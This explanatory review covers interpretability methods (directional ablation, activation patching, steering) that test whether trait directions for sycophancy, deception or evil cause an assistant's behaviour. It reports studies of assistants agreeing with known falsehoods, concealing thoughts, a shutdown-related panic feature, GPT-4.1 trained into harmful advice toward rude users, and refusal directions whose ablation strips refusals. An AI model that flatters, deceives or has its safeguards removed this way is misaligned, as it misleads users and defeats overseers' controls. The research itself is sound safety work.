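# Ablation and activation patching as tests of whether a language model needs a trait direction to act out the trait

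## What is a trait direction, and why might it mark a subject and not a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which they call pretraining, and then train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. The resulting assistant sometimes has traits nobody wanted, such as flattering users, agreeing with their mistakes or telling them things that are untrue. Researchers have found that many such traits correspond to a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), and that the strength of this direction tracks the trait. Researchers use different names for these directions, but this section calls them all "trait directions".

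A model may process text about a trait, such as a story about a flatterer, or it may show the trait itself by flattering the person it is talking to. If the same direction is strong in both cases, it might help produce the flattery. It might equally be a topic label that the model would compute for any text about flattery. Researchers try to find out which by intervening while the model runs. In ablation, they remove the direction and check whether the behaviour stops. In activation patching, they copy all or part of an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another.

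### Activations, heads and features

For every token, a model keeps a long vector of numbers, which each layer of the network updates by addition. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, define this *residual stream* as the vector at a layer's output, the sum of what the layer received and what it computed:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + u_l$$

Here $h_{l-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, and $u_l$ is what the layer adds to it. Since layers don't replace the vector, whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

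Some of each contribution comes from *attention heads*, units that move information from one token position to another. When a user makes a claim and asks the assistant to confirm it, heads carry information about the claim forward to the position where the reply begins. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, counts 208 heads in Google's small Gemma-2-2B and 5,120 in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B.

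A direction is a vector in the same space as the residual stream. Its strength at a token is the dot product of the token's activation with the direction, scaled to length one. This number is large when the activation points that way and near zero when the activation is nearly perpendicular to it. Interpretability research relies heavily on the idea that networks represent concepts as directions.

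Researchers can look for such directions without deciding beforehand what they should stand for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network, trained to rebuild a model's activations as a weighted sum of learned directions, or *features*, using very few at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A researcher then reads the passages on which a feature is most active and gives it a name, such as "sycophantic praise". The name therefore describes what activates the feature, not necessarily how the feature affects the model's output.

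### Extracting a sycophancy vector

The other common method starts with the trait. A *difference of means* is the average activation on examples with the trait minus the average on examples without it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of research by Runjin Chen and colleagues, applies this method to sycophancy, evil and the tendency to make up facts in two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An automated pipeline computes the direction from the trait's name and a plain-language description.

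*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), a later adaptation of the recipe, uses a frontier model to write five pairs of system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair calls for the trait and the other calls for its opposite. The frontier model also writes a scoring rubric and forty questions, half for extraction and half for later evaluation. The model under study then answers each question ten times under each prompt. With twenty extraction questions, that gives a thousand answers for the trait and a thousand for its opposite. A language model acting as judge discards answers that do not match their prompt, such as a frank answer given under an instruction to flatter.

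What remains is arithmetic. In the version that Moskvoretskii and colleagues use, one averages the residual stream at layer $l$ over the tokens of each surviving answer, averages again within each set, and subtracts:

$$v_l = \bar{h}_l^{+} - \bar{h}_l^{-}$$

The plus sign marks the sycophantic answers and the minus sign marks the others. Anthropic's researchers check the vector by *steering* with it, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. Adding the sycophancy vector makes the model fawn on the user. They also found that the vector is already active before an answer starts, and is more active when the prompt is followed by a sycophantic answer.

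That last result illustrates the difficulty. The researchers varied the behaviour by changing the system prompt, from prompts that discourage the trait to prompts that encourage it. But a prompt that encourages flattery also introduces flattery as a subject. The same is true of the extraction step, because the instructions are still in the context while the model writes its answers. The subject and the behaviour therefore increase together, and subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, including the difference in subject.

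A difference of means can mix a trait's subject with its behaviour, as an invented model with only two numbers in its residual stream shows. The first number measures how much the text concerns flattery, and the second measures how close the assistant is to giving way to the user. Sycophantic answers average (3, 2) and frank ones (1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 2), or roughly (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length one. A magazine article on flattery, at (3, 0), scores 2.1 along this direction. An assistant quietly giving in to a user's error, at (0, 3), also scores 2.1, so the score alone doesn't distinguish the subject from the behaviour. Real residual streams have thousands of unlabelled dimensions, so nobody can look up which part of a sycophancy vector represents the subject and which represents the behaviour.

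### Depiction and enactment

The article and the surrender illustrate a distinction found in all the experiments on trait directions. *Depiction* is text that describes or discusses a trait, or shows it in a character other than the assistant. *Enactment* is the assistant showing the trait in how it treats the user or handles the task.

When a user asks for a short story in which a courtier praises the king's dreadful poem, and the model writes the courtier's compliments well, it is depicting flattery. When a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and asks the assistant to agree, the assistant enacts flattery by agreeing, even though its reply may never mention flattery. The model writes the text in both cases, so the difference is whether the flattery is a character's conduct or the assistant's.

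*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) defines sycophancy in the strict sense as agreement with a claim that the model knows to be false. This further condition separates sycophancy from ignorance, since an assistant that does not know Australia's capital may agree that it is Sydney by mistake. The study therefore keeps only facts that a model judges correctly.

Role-play falls between the two. An assistant that is told by its system prompt to be a sycophant, and then praises the user's bad idea, is enacting the trait toward that user, but it is also following a written description of a character. The persona-vector recipe takes all its positive examples from role-play like this, so its vectors may not mark enactment alone. Templeton and colleagues gave a related warning about their own features for lying and deception, which was that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually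 lying are three different things.

### The claim that the assistant and characters share representations

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, Anthropic, February 2026) offers an explanation for why one direction would respond to both. To predict text well, a model in pretraining has to simulate the beliefs, aims and temperaments of the people in that text. Further training then picks out and refines one such character, the Assistant. On this account, the model characterises the Assistant with the same internal representations it uses for characters in its training text, rather than with separate machinery for its own conduct.

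This matters a good deal for safety work. If a deceptive assistant has much the same internal state as a model reading about a deceptive human, developers can study deception in ordinary text, where examples are plentiful, and use what they find to audit the assistant.

Some of the evidence comes from three sparse autoencoder features, listed in *The persona selection model*, that are active in both settings. An "inner conflict" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when the model faces an ethical dilemma and on stories about characters who face one. In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" is active when the model fails to reveal something it knows and on stories about people who conceal their feelings. A "panic" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to a threat of shutdown and to descriptions of panicking people. These examples are suggestive, but they were selected,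 and they show only when the features are active.

Much of the other evidence comes from steering. Templeton and colleagues set their sycophantic praise feature to five times its highest observed value and told the model that they had coined the saying "Stop and smell the roses". Claude normally points out that the saying is old, but with the feature turned up, it hailed the user as a genius. The texts that most activate the feature are gushing compliments between people, so a direction named for depictions of a trait made the model act the trait out. Marks and colleagues also cite the persona vectors and a "toxic persona" feature from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). That feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers could use it to turn misbehaviour up or down.

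They also rely on Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), who in *The Assistant Axis* had models play 275 roles and computed an axis by subtracting the average activation across roles from the average for the default assistant. Steering models away from the assistant end of this axis made them readier to take on other identities. For Gemma 2 27B, the only one of the three models with an available base version (the model after pretraining), the researchers fed the assistant model's role-play transcripts to the base model. The main dimensions of variation were nearly identical in the two models. This is good evidence that the geometry predates assistant training, but not that the assistant's behaviour depends on it, since the base model was only processing text the assistant model had written.

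Moskvoretskii and colleagues have since found more direct evidence linking depiction to enactment. Base models do not follow system prompts, so the team replaced the instruction with a third-person description of a man named Alex, who "operates with intent to cause harm", and asked what Alex would do on finding a neighbour's wallet. Vectors built from OLMo-3-7B's continuations only 0.22% of the way through pretraining could steer the finished assistant toward the trait. In a test on evil, the team built vectors from descriptions, dialogues and narrated stories, then tried each on the other formats. Most combinations worked, to varying degrees. On a 100-point scale, a vector from narration raised evil in dialogue by 25.5 points, while a vector from dialogue raised it in narration by 3.7, too little to rule out chance (p = 0.064). In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors built before 13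 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the assistant version.

So a direction found in text about a third person can steer the assistant's behaviour, which is harder to dismiss than a shared activation. But these experiments only show how the model responds to a value that the experimenter imposes, sometimes one far above any the model would reach by itself. They don't show whether the model uses the direction when it flatters someone unprompted.

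Some of the assistant's representations form after pretraining, and others are reused from it. Marks and colleagues warn that the reused ones may be systematically easier to interpret. Researchers would then find a disproportionate number of them, which would make the theory look better supported than it is. Marks and colleagues call this a streetlight effect. The worry applies to at least one study they cite. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on data that contained no conversations in the human-and-assistant format, so a feature that is active only when the assistant itself misbehaves would have had little chance of showing up.

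*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) complicates this picture. It compared features in Gemma-3-4B-IT when the model answered as itself, played a persona and wrote a story. Personas kept a core of features associated with the assistant, but story characters did not. Features that bring out assistant-like conduct were absent from the story setting at the two deeper layers, though there were only five such features at one layer and two at the other. More importantly, the study discarded any feature that was about equally common in all settings, because it was looking for differences between the speakers. It could therefore have discarded a flattery feature shared by the assistant and the courtier. The study shows that the model represents the speaker's identity differently across settings, but the model could still represent the speaker's traits in the same way.

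Behavioural evidence leans toward the model using the same trait direction for characters and for its assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helpful human who begins to give subtly harmful advice after an insult. The assistant then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. When all the training stories were harmless, the rate with rude users was 0.9%. The paper suggests that this result may conflict with the persona selection model, since no AI appears in the stories, but the result seems to support the narrower claim that the model connects characters with its assistant. The experiment does not identify the internal route, and because training changes the network, it cannot show what an existing direction did before training.

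The LessWrong post *role playing vs self modelling* raises a philosophical objection to reading too much into shared representations. It describes a man who used to be Joe Smith and now believes he is Jesus, and predicts that his brain would use basically the same representations. If so, shared representations cannot show whether a mind is playing a character or has become one. This matters less for trait directions than it first appears, because we can still ask which internal quantities the assistant's behaviour depends on, whether it is playing a part or is something more like a self.

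### Four hypotheses

If a direction is strong both while the model writes the courtier's scene and while the assistant agrees about Sydney, there are at least four possible explanations.

A trait direction may register only the subject. The model would then compute "this has to do with flattery" for the same reason that it computes "this is in French", and the behaviour would come from elsewhere. The direction would still be active when the assistant itself gives in to the user, because that text also has to do with flattery. Simpler features are well documented to detect something without having much effect on the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features of two Gemma-2 models on how well their activity matches particular input words and on how far they raise the probability of those words in the output. Features rarely scored high on both.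 One early-layer feature responded reliably to the word "primary", yet moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering produced the word "school" over and over, as though "primary" had just appeared. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, while both were low in middle layers. The scores concern single words, so the results do not carry over directly to something as diffuse as sycophancy, but they show that a feature's function cannot be inferred from the texts that activate it.

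Alternatively, the direction may drive both depiction and enactment. On this reading, which is the closest to the persona selection model, one representation of a flattering speaker shapes the lines of whoever is speaking, whether the courtier or the assistant. We would therefore expect the direction to be active in both settings.

A direction might also drive only enactment and still be far from zero during the story, because a value can be present without being used. Later attention heads might use the direction at the positions where the assistant answers a user but not where a character speaks, while other parts of the model produce the courtier's compliments. The two-number example gives a more ordinary reason. An extracted vector can be part topic and part behaviour, and it will then be active on a story even if only its behavioural part ever affects what the assistant does.

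The remaining possibility is that the direction represents an earlier judgement, such as "this statement is false", which the behaviour then overrides. Pandey contrasts two accounts of an assistant that agrees with a user's error about Sydney. In "blind agreement", the model does not distinguish the error from a correct belief. In the "registered-but-overridden" account, it detects the error by the same means as any other false statement, but later components produce agreement anyway. A direction for falsehood would then be active in every case of strict sycophancy, which requires a claim that the model knows to be false. It would also be active when the courtier calls a bad poem superb. It would accompany the flattery without causing it, and might even work against it.

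Some ways of building a sycophancy direction make this confusion easy. Pandey contrasts prompts in which the user holds a wrong opinion with prompts in which the user holds a right one, using the same template. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* uses paired examples that keep the user's pressure and the assistant's reply the same and change only whether the claim is true. Both are careful designs that remove the instruction to flatter, which confounds the persona-vector recipe, but a vector that separates such pairs could easily be a vector for false claims.

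None of the four accounts has to hold for a whole trait. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) examined three hypothesised modes of sycophancy across 948 situations of social pressure. The outputs were so alike that a classifier using only the text was right just 57.8% of the time, yet the internal representations were perfectly separable from layer 14 onward. A single sycophancy vector may therefore be an average over several representations, one of which might drive the behaviour while another only tracks the topic. Measuring activity in more stories and conversations will not show which account is right, because the direction could be strong in both settings under all four. The accounts differ in what the rest of the model does with the value, and testing that requires changing the value.

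## How is a direction removed or patched?

The simplest change is to set the value to zero. Let $h$ be the residual stream at one token and $v$ a trait direction of length one. The direction's strength there is $h \cdot v$, the *component* of $h$ along $v$. Directional ablation subtracts exactly that much of the direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

Another invented model has only two numbers in its residual stream, with $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component of $h$ along $v$ is $2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 2$. Ablation subtracts $2v$, or $(1.2, 1.6)$, and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The component is now $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0$, although both numbers in the activation are still nonzero. A later layer that reads the activation along $v$ therefore gets zero on every prompt.

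Ablation leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, that is almost the whole activation, so ablation is much more targeted than deleting a head or a layer. It can still disturb other concepts. Suppose a later head uses only the first of the two numbers, for something unrelated to the trait. Ablation changes that head's input from 2 to 0.8. Any direction that overlaps with $v$ is affected in this way.

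### Zero, an average, or several directions at once

Setting the component to zero removes a trait only if zero corresponds to the trait's absence. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) argue in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* that it often doesn't, because typical activations lie far from zero and most behaviours are typically present to some degree. Suppose frank answers averaged 5 along a sycophancy direction and sycophantic answers averaged 7. Ablation would then move a typical sycophantic answer from 7 to 0, which is 5 units below the frank average.

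Mean ablation avoids this by putting an average value $m$ back in place of the component:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + m\,v$$

If $m$ is 0.5, the example becomes $(0.8, -0.6) + 0.5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.1, -0.2)$. Mean ablation also includes replacing a whole activation, or the whole output of a head, with its average. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the mean slightly more principled than zero because a zero activation has no special meaning.

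The choice of average matters. If half the examples in a dataset are sycophantic, using the mean over the whole dataset leaves a moderate amount of sycophancy in every answer. Marshall and colleagues instead use the mean over examples without the behaviour, which sets the component to its usual level in those examples. In one model with an unusual recurrent design, zeroing the direction made the output gibberish, and their method restored fluency.

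A trait may also occupy several directions. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, stack $k$ directions as the rows of a matrix $V$ and remove the whole subspace that they span:

$$h' = (I - P)\,h, \qquad P = V^\top (V V^\top)^{\dagger}\, V$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace, $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which is the ordinary inverse unless some of the directions are redundant. The matrix formula is needed because subtracting each component of the original $h$ separately gives the wrong answer when the directions overlap. If we add a second direction $w = (1, 0)$ to the example, the component of $h$ along $w$ is also 2. Subtracting both $2v$ and $2w$ counts the overlap twice and gives $(-1.2, -0.6)$, which still has a component of −1.2 along $v$. The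 matrix formula gives $(0, 0)$, because $v$ and $w$ span the whole two-dimensional space.

That result also illustrates the drawback of removing more directions, which is that less of the activation is left. Wang and colleagues found that answers from Qwen2.5-3B, the smaller of the two models they studied, began to lose coherence once they removed three directions.

### Patching a direction, and why negative steering is not removal

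The replacement value can also come from a particular run of the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, write patching along one direction as follows, with the notation changed to match the rest of this section:

$$h' = h + (h_{\text{source}} \cdot v - h \cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose the example activation comes from a run in which the user insists that Sydney is Australia's capital. In a source run, the user asks for the capital without offering an opinion, and the component along the direction at the matching token is −1. Patching lowers the component by 3, from 2 to −1, and gives $(2, 1) - 3 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.2, -1.4)$. The rest of the activation still comes from the run with the insistent user.

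Steering with a fixed multiple $\alpha$, or $h' = h + \alpha v$, gives $(0.2, -1.4)$ as well when $\alpha = -3$, so on this token the two operations are identical. They part company on the next token, where the component might start at 0.5:

| Operation | Activation, from $h = (2, 1)$ | Component, starting at 2 | Component, starting at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
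| Mean ablation to 0.5 | (1.1, −0.2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patching in −1 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | −1 |
| Steering by −3 | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 | −2.5 |

Ablation and patching set the component to a chosen value, whereas steering shifts it by a fixed amount. If the component is 2 on one token and 0.5 on another, removing it by steering would take a shift of −2 on the first and −0.5 on the second. A fixed shift large enough to cancel the trait where it is strongest will make the component negative on every weaker token, and a direction's negative side can have its own meaning. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) describes a direction with positive sentiment at one end and negative sentiment at the other. When the researchers subtracted more and more of it from a model that was continuing a glowing film review, the review became increasingly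 hostile rather than neutral. Similarly, subtracting a sycophancy vector might make an assistant contrary. It would agree with fewer errors, but that would not show whether its earlier agreement had depended on the vector.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports both steering and ablation results for Llama-3.3-70B's tendency to answer a mildly awkward request with a clarifying question. The model did this on about 40% of 50 test prompts. Steering by −12 reduced the rate to zero, while ablating the same direction reduced it only to 18%. The typical activation at the steered layer has a length of about 12, so the push was about as large as the activation itself. The comparison is not perfectly clean, since steering acted at one layer and ablation at all 80, but the difference is what one would expect if steering had pushed activations well past the point where the direction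 is removed.

Patching can also make a component negative, as the example shows, but the −1 is a value the model itself produced at the same place on a similar prompt.

### Every layer, or only one

The formulas apply to one token at one layer, so an experimenter has to choose where to use them. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) add a direction at a single layer but ablate it at every layer and every token position. Many others have since copied this choice.

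The asymmetry arises because additions to the residual stream persist, but layer 11 can undo a removal at layer 10 by writing the direction again. Suppose ablation has left the example at $(0.8, -0.6)$ and the next layer adds $(0.9, 1.2)$, which is 1.5 times $v$. The activation becomes $(1.7, 0.6)$, and its component along $v$ is back at 1.5. Ablating again after that layer returns the activation to $(0.8, -0.6)$. Jalal-Kamali gives this rewriting by later layers as the reason for projecting the direction out at all 80 layers.

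Token positions raise the same problem, since attention heads can copy the direction from any earlier token that still has it. Tigges and colleagues measured how much the choice of positions matters, using film reviews that the model Pythia-2.8b classified perfectly as positive or negative. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and layer cut accuracy to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random directions changed the results by less than 1%. Ablating the sentiment direction only at commas reduced accuracy by 18%, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model seems to store a running summary of each clause there. Replacing the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation reduced accuracy by 19%, so the sentiment direction appears to hold nearly everything the commas contribute to the task.

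Ablating the direction everywhere tests whether the model can produce the behaviour without ever having a component along it. Ablating it at a single layer, across all tokens, is a narrower test of whether later computation needs what the earlier layers have written along that direction. Marshall and colleagues note that an edit to a layer's full output leaves no path around the edit. If the behaviour still survives, either later layers never used the component, or they recomputed it from the rest of the activation, which is one form of self-repair.

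Ablating everywhere has its own weakness, because it assumes that one direction has the same meaning throughout the network. Jalal-Kamali took the direction from layer 40. If that direction represents something else at layer 5, the ablation erases that too, and the behaviour might change for an unrelated reason. *Refit the Probe* (2026) instead ablates one layer at a time, using a direction fitted to that layer and comparing it with random directions at the same depth. It covers every layer because choosing the "best" one can be arbitrary. On a bracket-matching task, for example, a classifier reached an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers in every architecture trained for the study. Wang and colleagues ablate only between one third and two thirds of the way through the model.

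### Patching whole activations and single heads

In its basic form, patching copies everything at some location, such as the full residual stream at one token or the full output of one head, rather than a single direction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The first saves the model's activations on one prompt, the second runs the model on another prompt as a baseline, and the third repeats the second prompt with one saved activation in place of the model's own. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that explains these techniques to non-experts, uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If an activation copied from the first prompt makes the model place the Colosseum in Paris, that activation carried the identity of the landmark.

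To test a trait, one prompt is chosen that elicits the behaviour and another that does not. Copying an activation from the trait-free run into the trait run tests necessity. For example, the user insists that Australia's capital is Sydney, but one head's output is replaced with its output from the run without the insistence. If the assistant then answers "Canberra", its agreement with the user depended on that head's original output. Copying from the trait run into the trait-free run tests sufficiency. Here the user has not mentioned Sydney, and the experiment tests whether that one head's output is enough to make the assistant say it.

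The usual names for these experiments can be confusing because the same experiment can test sufficiency or necessity, depending on which behaviour one is trying to explain. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one, and say that it reveals which activations are *sufficient* to restore the clean behaviour. With sycophancy, the clean behaviour is the honest answer. If a copied activation is sufficient to restore honesty, the activation it replaced was necessary for the sycophancy.

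The two tests can also disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two simple circuits. Suppose two heads carry the user's opinion and either is enough to make the assistant agree. The necessity test misses both heads, because replacing one head's output in the trait run leaves the other still carrying the opinion. The sufficiency test finds both, because copying either output into the trait-free run produces agreement. If agreement instead requires both heads, the necessity test finds them, because replacing either output stops the agreement, while the sufficiency test misses them, because copying only one output doesn't produce it. A negative result for a single head is therefore weak evidence that the head doesn't matter until someone has also tested the heads in combination.

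*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies the necessity test to multiple-choice science questions. In the plain run, the prompt contains only the question. In the other run, the user adds a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". The researchers copy activations from the plain run into the run with the opinion, always at the last token of the prompt, just before the model names its answer.

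They first copy the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. At an early layer this should have little effect, because the opinion is still stored at earlier tokens and later heads will copy it to the last one. At the final layer it must restore the plain answer completely, because no layers remain to change it. The opinion therefore starts to reach the last token at the layer where the effect starts to rise. They then copy the output of one head at a time, which changes a single term in the residual stream's sum and can identify the heads that moved the opinion.

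Patching can only reveal components that handle a *difference* between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if one prompt is in English and the other is its Italian translation, patching will find where the model stores the language and may miss how it recalls the fact. The prompts of Chen and colleagues differ in the user's opinion, but the model's answers also differ, so a head with a large effect may handle either the opinion or the answer. They therefore add a third prompt with no opinion, in which the correct answer and a wrong one have swapped letters. The model should name a different letter because the correct answer has moved. A head that matters in this comparison helps select an answer, while one that matters only when there is an opinion is more likely to carry the opinion.

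Copying a whole activation moves everything that differs between the runs, so it can't show on its own that a trait direction caused the effect. To test the direction, researchers can patch the same location twice, once in full and once only along the direction. Tigges and colleagues did this in the small model GPT-2, on the adjectives and verbs of short film reviews. Full patches reversed the model's classification of the review 97% of the time, and patches along the sentiment direction alone reversed it 58% of the time. The direction therefore accounted for much of the effect, but something else in the activations at those words also contributed.

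### Measuring a partial effect

Most patches neither leave the answer alone nor reverse it completely, so researchers need a scale. The common one uses *logits*, the raw scores that a model computes for every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For the Sydney question, the logit difference is the score of "Canberra" minus the score of "Sydney". It is positive when the model favours the truth. The normalised logit difference expresses the patched value as a fraction of the distance between the two unpatched runs:

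$$\text{normalised logit difference} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{trait}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{trait}}}$$

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the trait run and 2.5 after patching. The score is $(2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75$, so the patch has reversed three quarters of the drop caused by the trait. A score of 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Scores can fall outside this range, and a negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards "Sydney".

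Other measures can score the same patch very differently. If we consider only the two answers, the probability of "Canberra" is 98% in the clean run, 12% in the trait run and 92% after patching, a recovery of 93%. If we checked only whether the answer was right, the patch would count as a complete success. A weaker patch that moved the logit difference from −2 to −0.5 would show no effect on that check, although the normalised difference is 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because each component of a model adds to it roughly in proportion to what it writes, whereas probabilities exaggerate changes near the point where the two answers are equally likely.

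This measure can mislead in removal tests. A patch that merely damages the model tends to even out the scores of the two answers, which brings their difference to 0. In the example, that gives $(0 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.33$, so the damage looks like a one-third recovery of honesty. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately to see whether "Canberra" went up or "Sydney" only came down.

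The measure also requires two known answer tokens. Flattery about a poem has no such pair, so researchers have to let the model write and count how often the behaviour appears. Jalal-Kamali, for instance, had a panel of six language models label each reply.

### From amnesic probing to trait directions

Removal tests predate the AI assistants they are now used to study. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context, uses properties such as a word's part of speech. They were responding to a habit of inferring that a model uses a property because a simple classifier, or probe, can be trained to read it from the model's activations. They trained a linear classifier to find the property, removed the directions it relied on, and trained a new classifier on what was left. They repeated this until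 no classifier could do appreciably better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

Removing coarse part-of-speech information took 264 directions and lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing as many random directions lowered it only to 90%, so the information mattered. A classifier could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing that information very slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues made the edit just before BERT's final prediction step, and they suggest that BERT may have used the information in an earlier layer. Across the six properties they tested, classifier accuracy was unrelated to how much removal hurt word prediction. Six is a small number, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a classifier can detect a property at a point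 where the model isn't using it.

The random control also shows a limit of the method. Erasing grammatical relations removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy to 12%. With so little of the activation left, it is hard to attribute the damage to any one property.

Activation patching developed in parallel. Makelov and colleagues trace its use in language models to work from 2020, including a study of gender bias by Jesse Vig and others. By 2023, Tigges and colleagues were using both methods to study sentiment, ablating and patching only one direction. They credit the patching method to a paper led by their co-author Atticus Geiger. They hoped such tools would one day help detect deception, though they thought it a bit naive to expect a single "deception direction".

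Arditi and colleagues made the approach widely known in 2024 with a study of why chat models decline some requests. In each of 13 open models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, they found one difference-of-means direction that affected refusal in both tests. Removing it largely stopped the model from refusing, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. A complex, trained-in behaviour seemed to depend on one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the study gave researchers a template for testing other behaviours.

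Much of the work since then has tested how far the template extends. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applied it to four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Ablation still had an effect, but the direction was harder to separate from the models' general abilities. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they were distinct but shared a substantial common part. Wang and colleagues found that one direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, but five directions could not reliably control refusal in general, such as when a model is instructed in its system prompt to decline everything.

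Other researchers have applied the method to behaviours besides refusal. Jalal-Kamali applied it to clarifying questions, and *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) applies it to sycophancy under pushback. That study cites Arditi and colleagues as the source of its approach, but also requires that a direction predict the behaviour from the activations before anyone intervenes on it.

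*Refit the Probe* raises a more basic challenge in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". There is some reason to take this seriously, because Elazar and colleagues had to remove at least 22 directions before linear classifiers could no longer detect even the simplest properties they studied. Removing one sycophancy vector may likewise leave a good deal of information about sycophancy in other directions, and an assistant that still flatters the user may be using those.

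## What does removal show that steering does not?

Steering can wrongly suggest that a direction causes flattery, because it can produce flattery through a direction that the model hardly uses when it flatters someone unprompted. A removal test can instead miss a direction that does cause it.

Suppose a model has two numbers in its residual stream. The first measures how far the assistant defers to the user and usually lies between 0 and 5. The second indicates whether flattery is the topic and usually lies between −1 and 1. A later layer makes the assistant agree whenever the first number plus a tenth of the second exceeds 3. On ordinary prompts the second number changes this total by at most 0.1, so it almost never decides the answer. But steering that adds 30 to the second number raises the total by 3. A prompt at (1, 0), on which the assistant would normally correct the user, moves to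 (1, 30), and the total rises from 1 to 4. This moves the activation across the *decision boundary*, the set of points where the behaviour switches, and the assistant agrees.

Ablation sets the second number to zero. For a sycophantic reply at (4, 1), this lowers the total from 4.1 to 4, so the assistant still agrees. The behaviour therefore doesn't depend on the second number on ordinary inputs, even though changing that number can change the behaviour.

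### Pushes outside the normal range

Real steering vectors can be just as oversized. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task. A Qwen model saw examples of present-tense verbs turned into the past tense, and a Llama model saw English words translated into Spanish. Each prompt also had a version with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrated the task. The vectors that restored the task on shuffled prompts were 77 times as long as the typical activation difference between the two versions in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama.

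At that size, the vectors achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the correct run's activations at the steered layer and every later one. When shrunk to the natural size, the vectors achieved 0.7% and 1.7%. Copying the correct run's activation at only the steered layer also did almost nothing, so the vectors can't have worked by recreating that activation. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task did at least as well when scaled to the same length. These results come from only two settings, chosen because steering worked well in them, and the edits covered one token. They still show that steering can succeed without reproducing anything the model does by itself.

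An edit can also work as intended. Shih and colleagues trained models to track the state of a simple system through a series of moves, then changed one stored bit of that state. In the two versions of the task, the models applied the next move to the altered value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. This test is more demanding than checking whether the final answer changes, but it requires a known rule for what should happen next, and nobody has such a rule for sycophancy.

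*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) raises the same concern about a published method for steering whether a model declines to answer questions. The method adds a vector about twice as long as the residual stream, which has a stronger effect than swapping in values from paired prompts. The paper concludes that steering tests control over a behaviour, not whether the model uses the feature.

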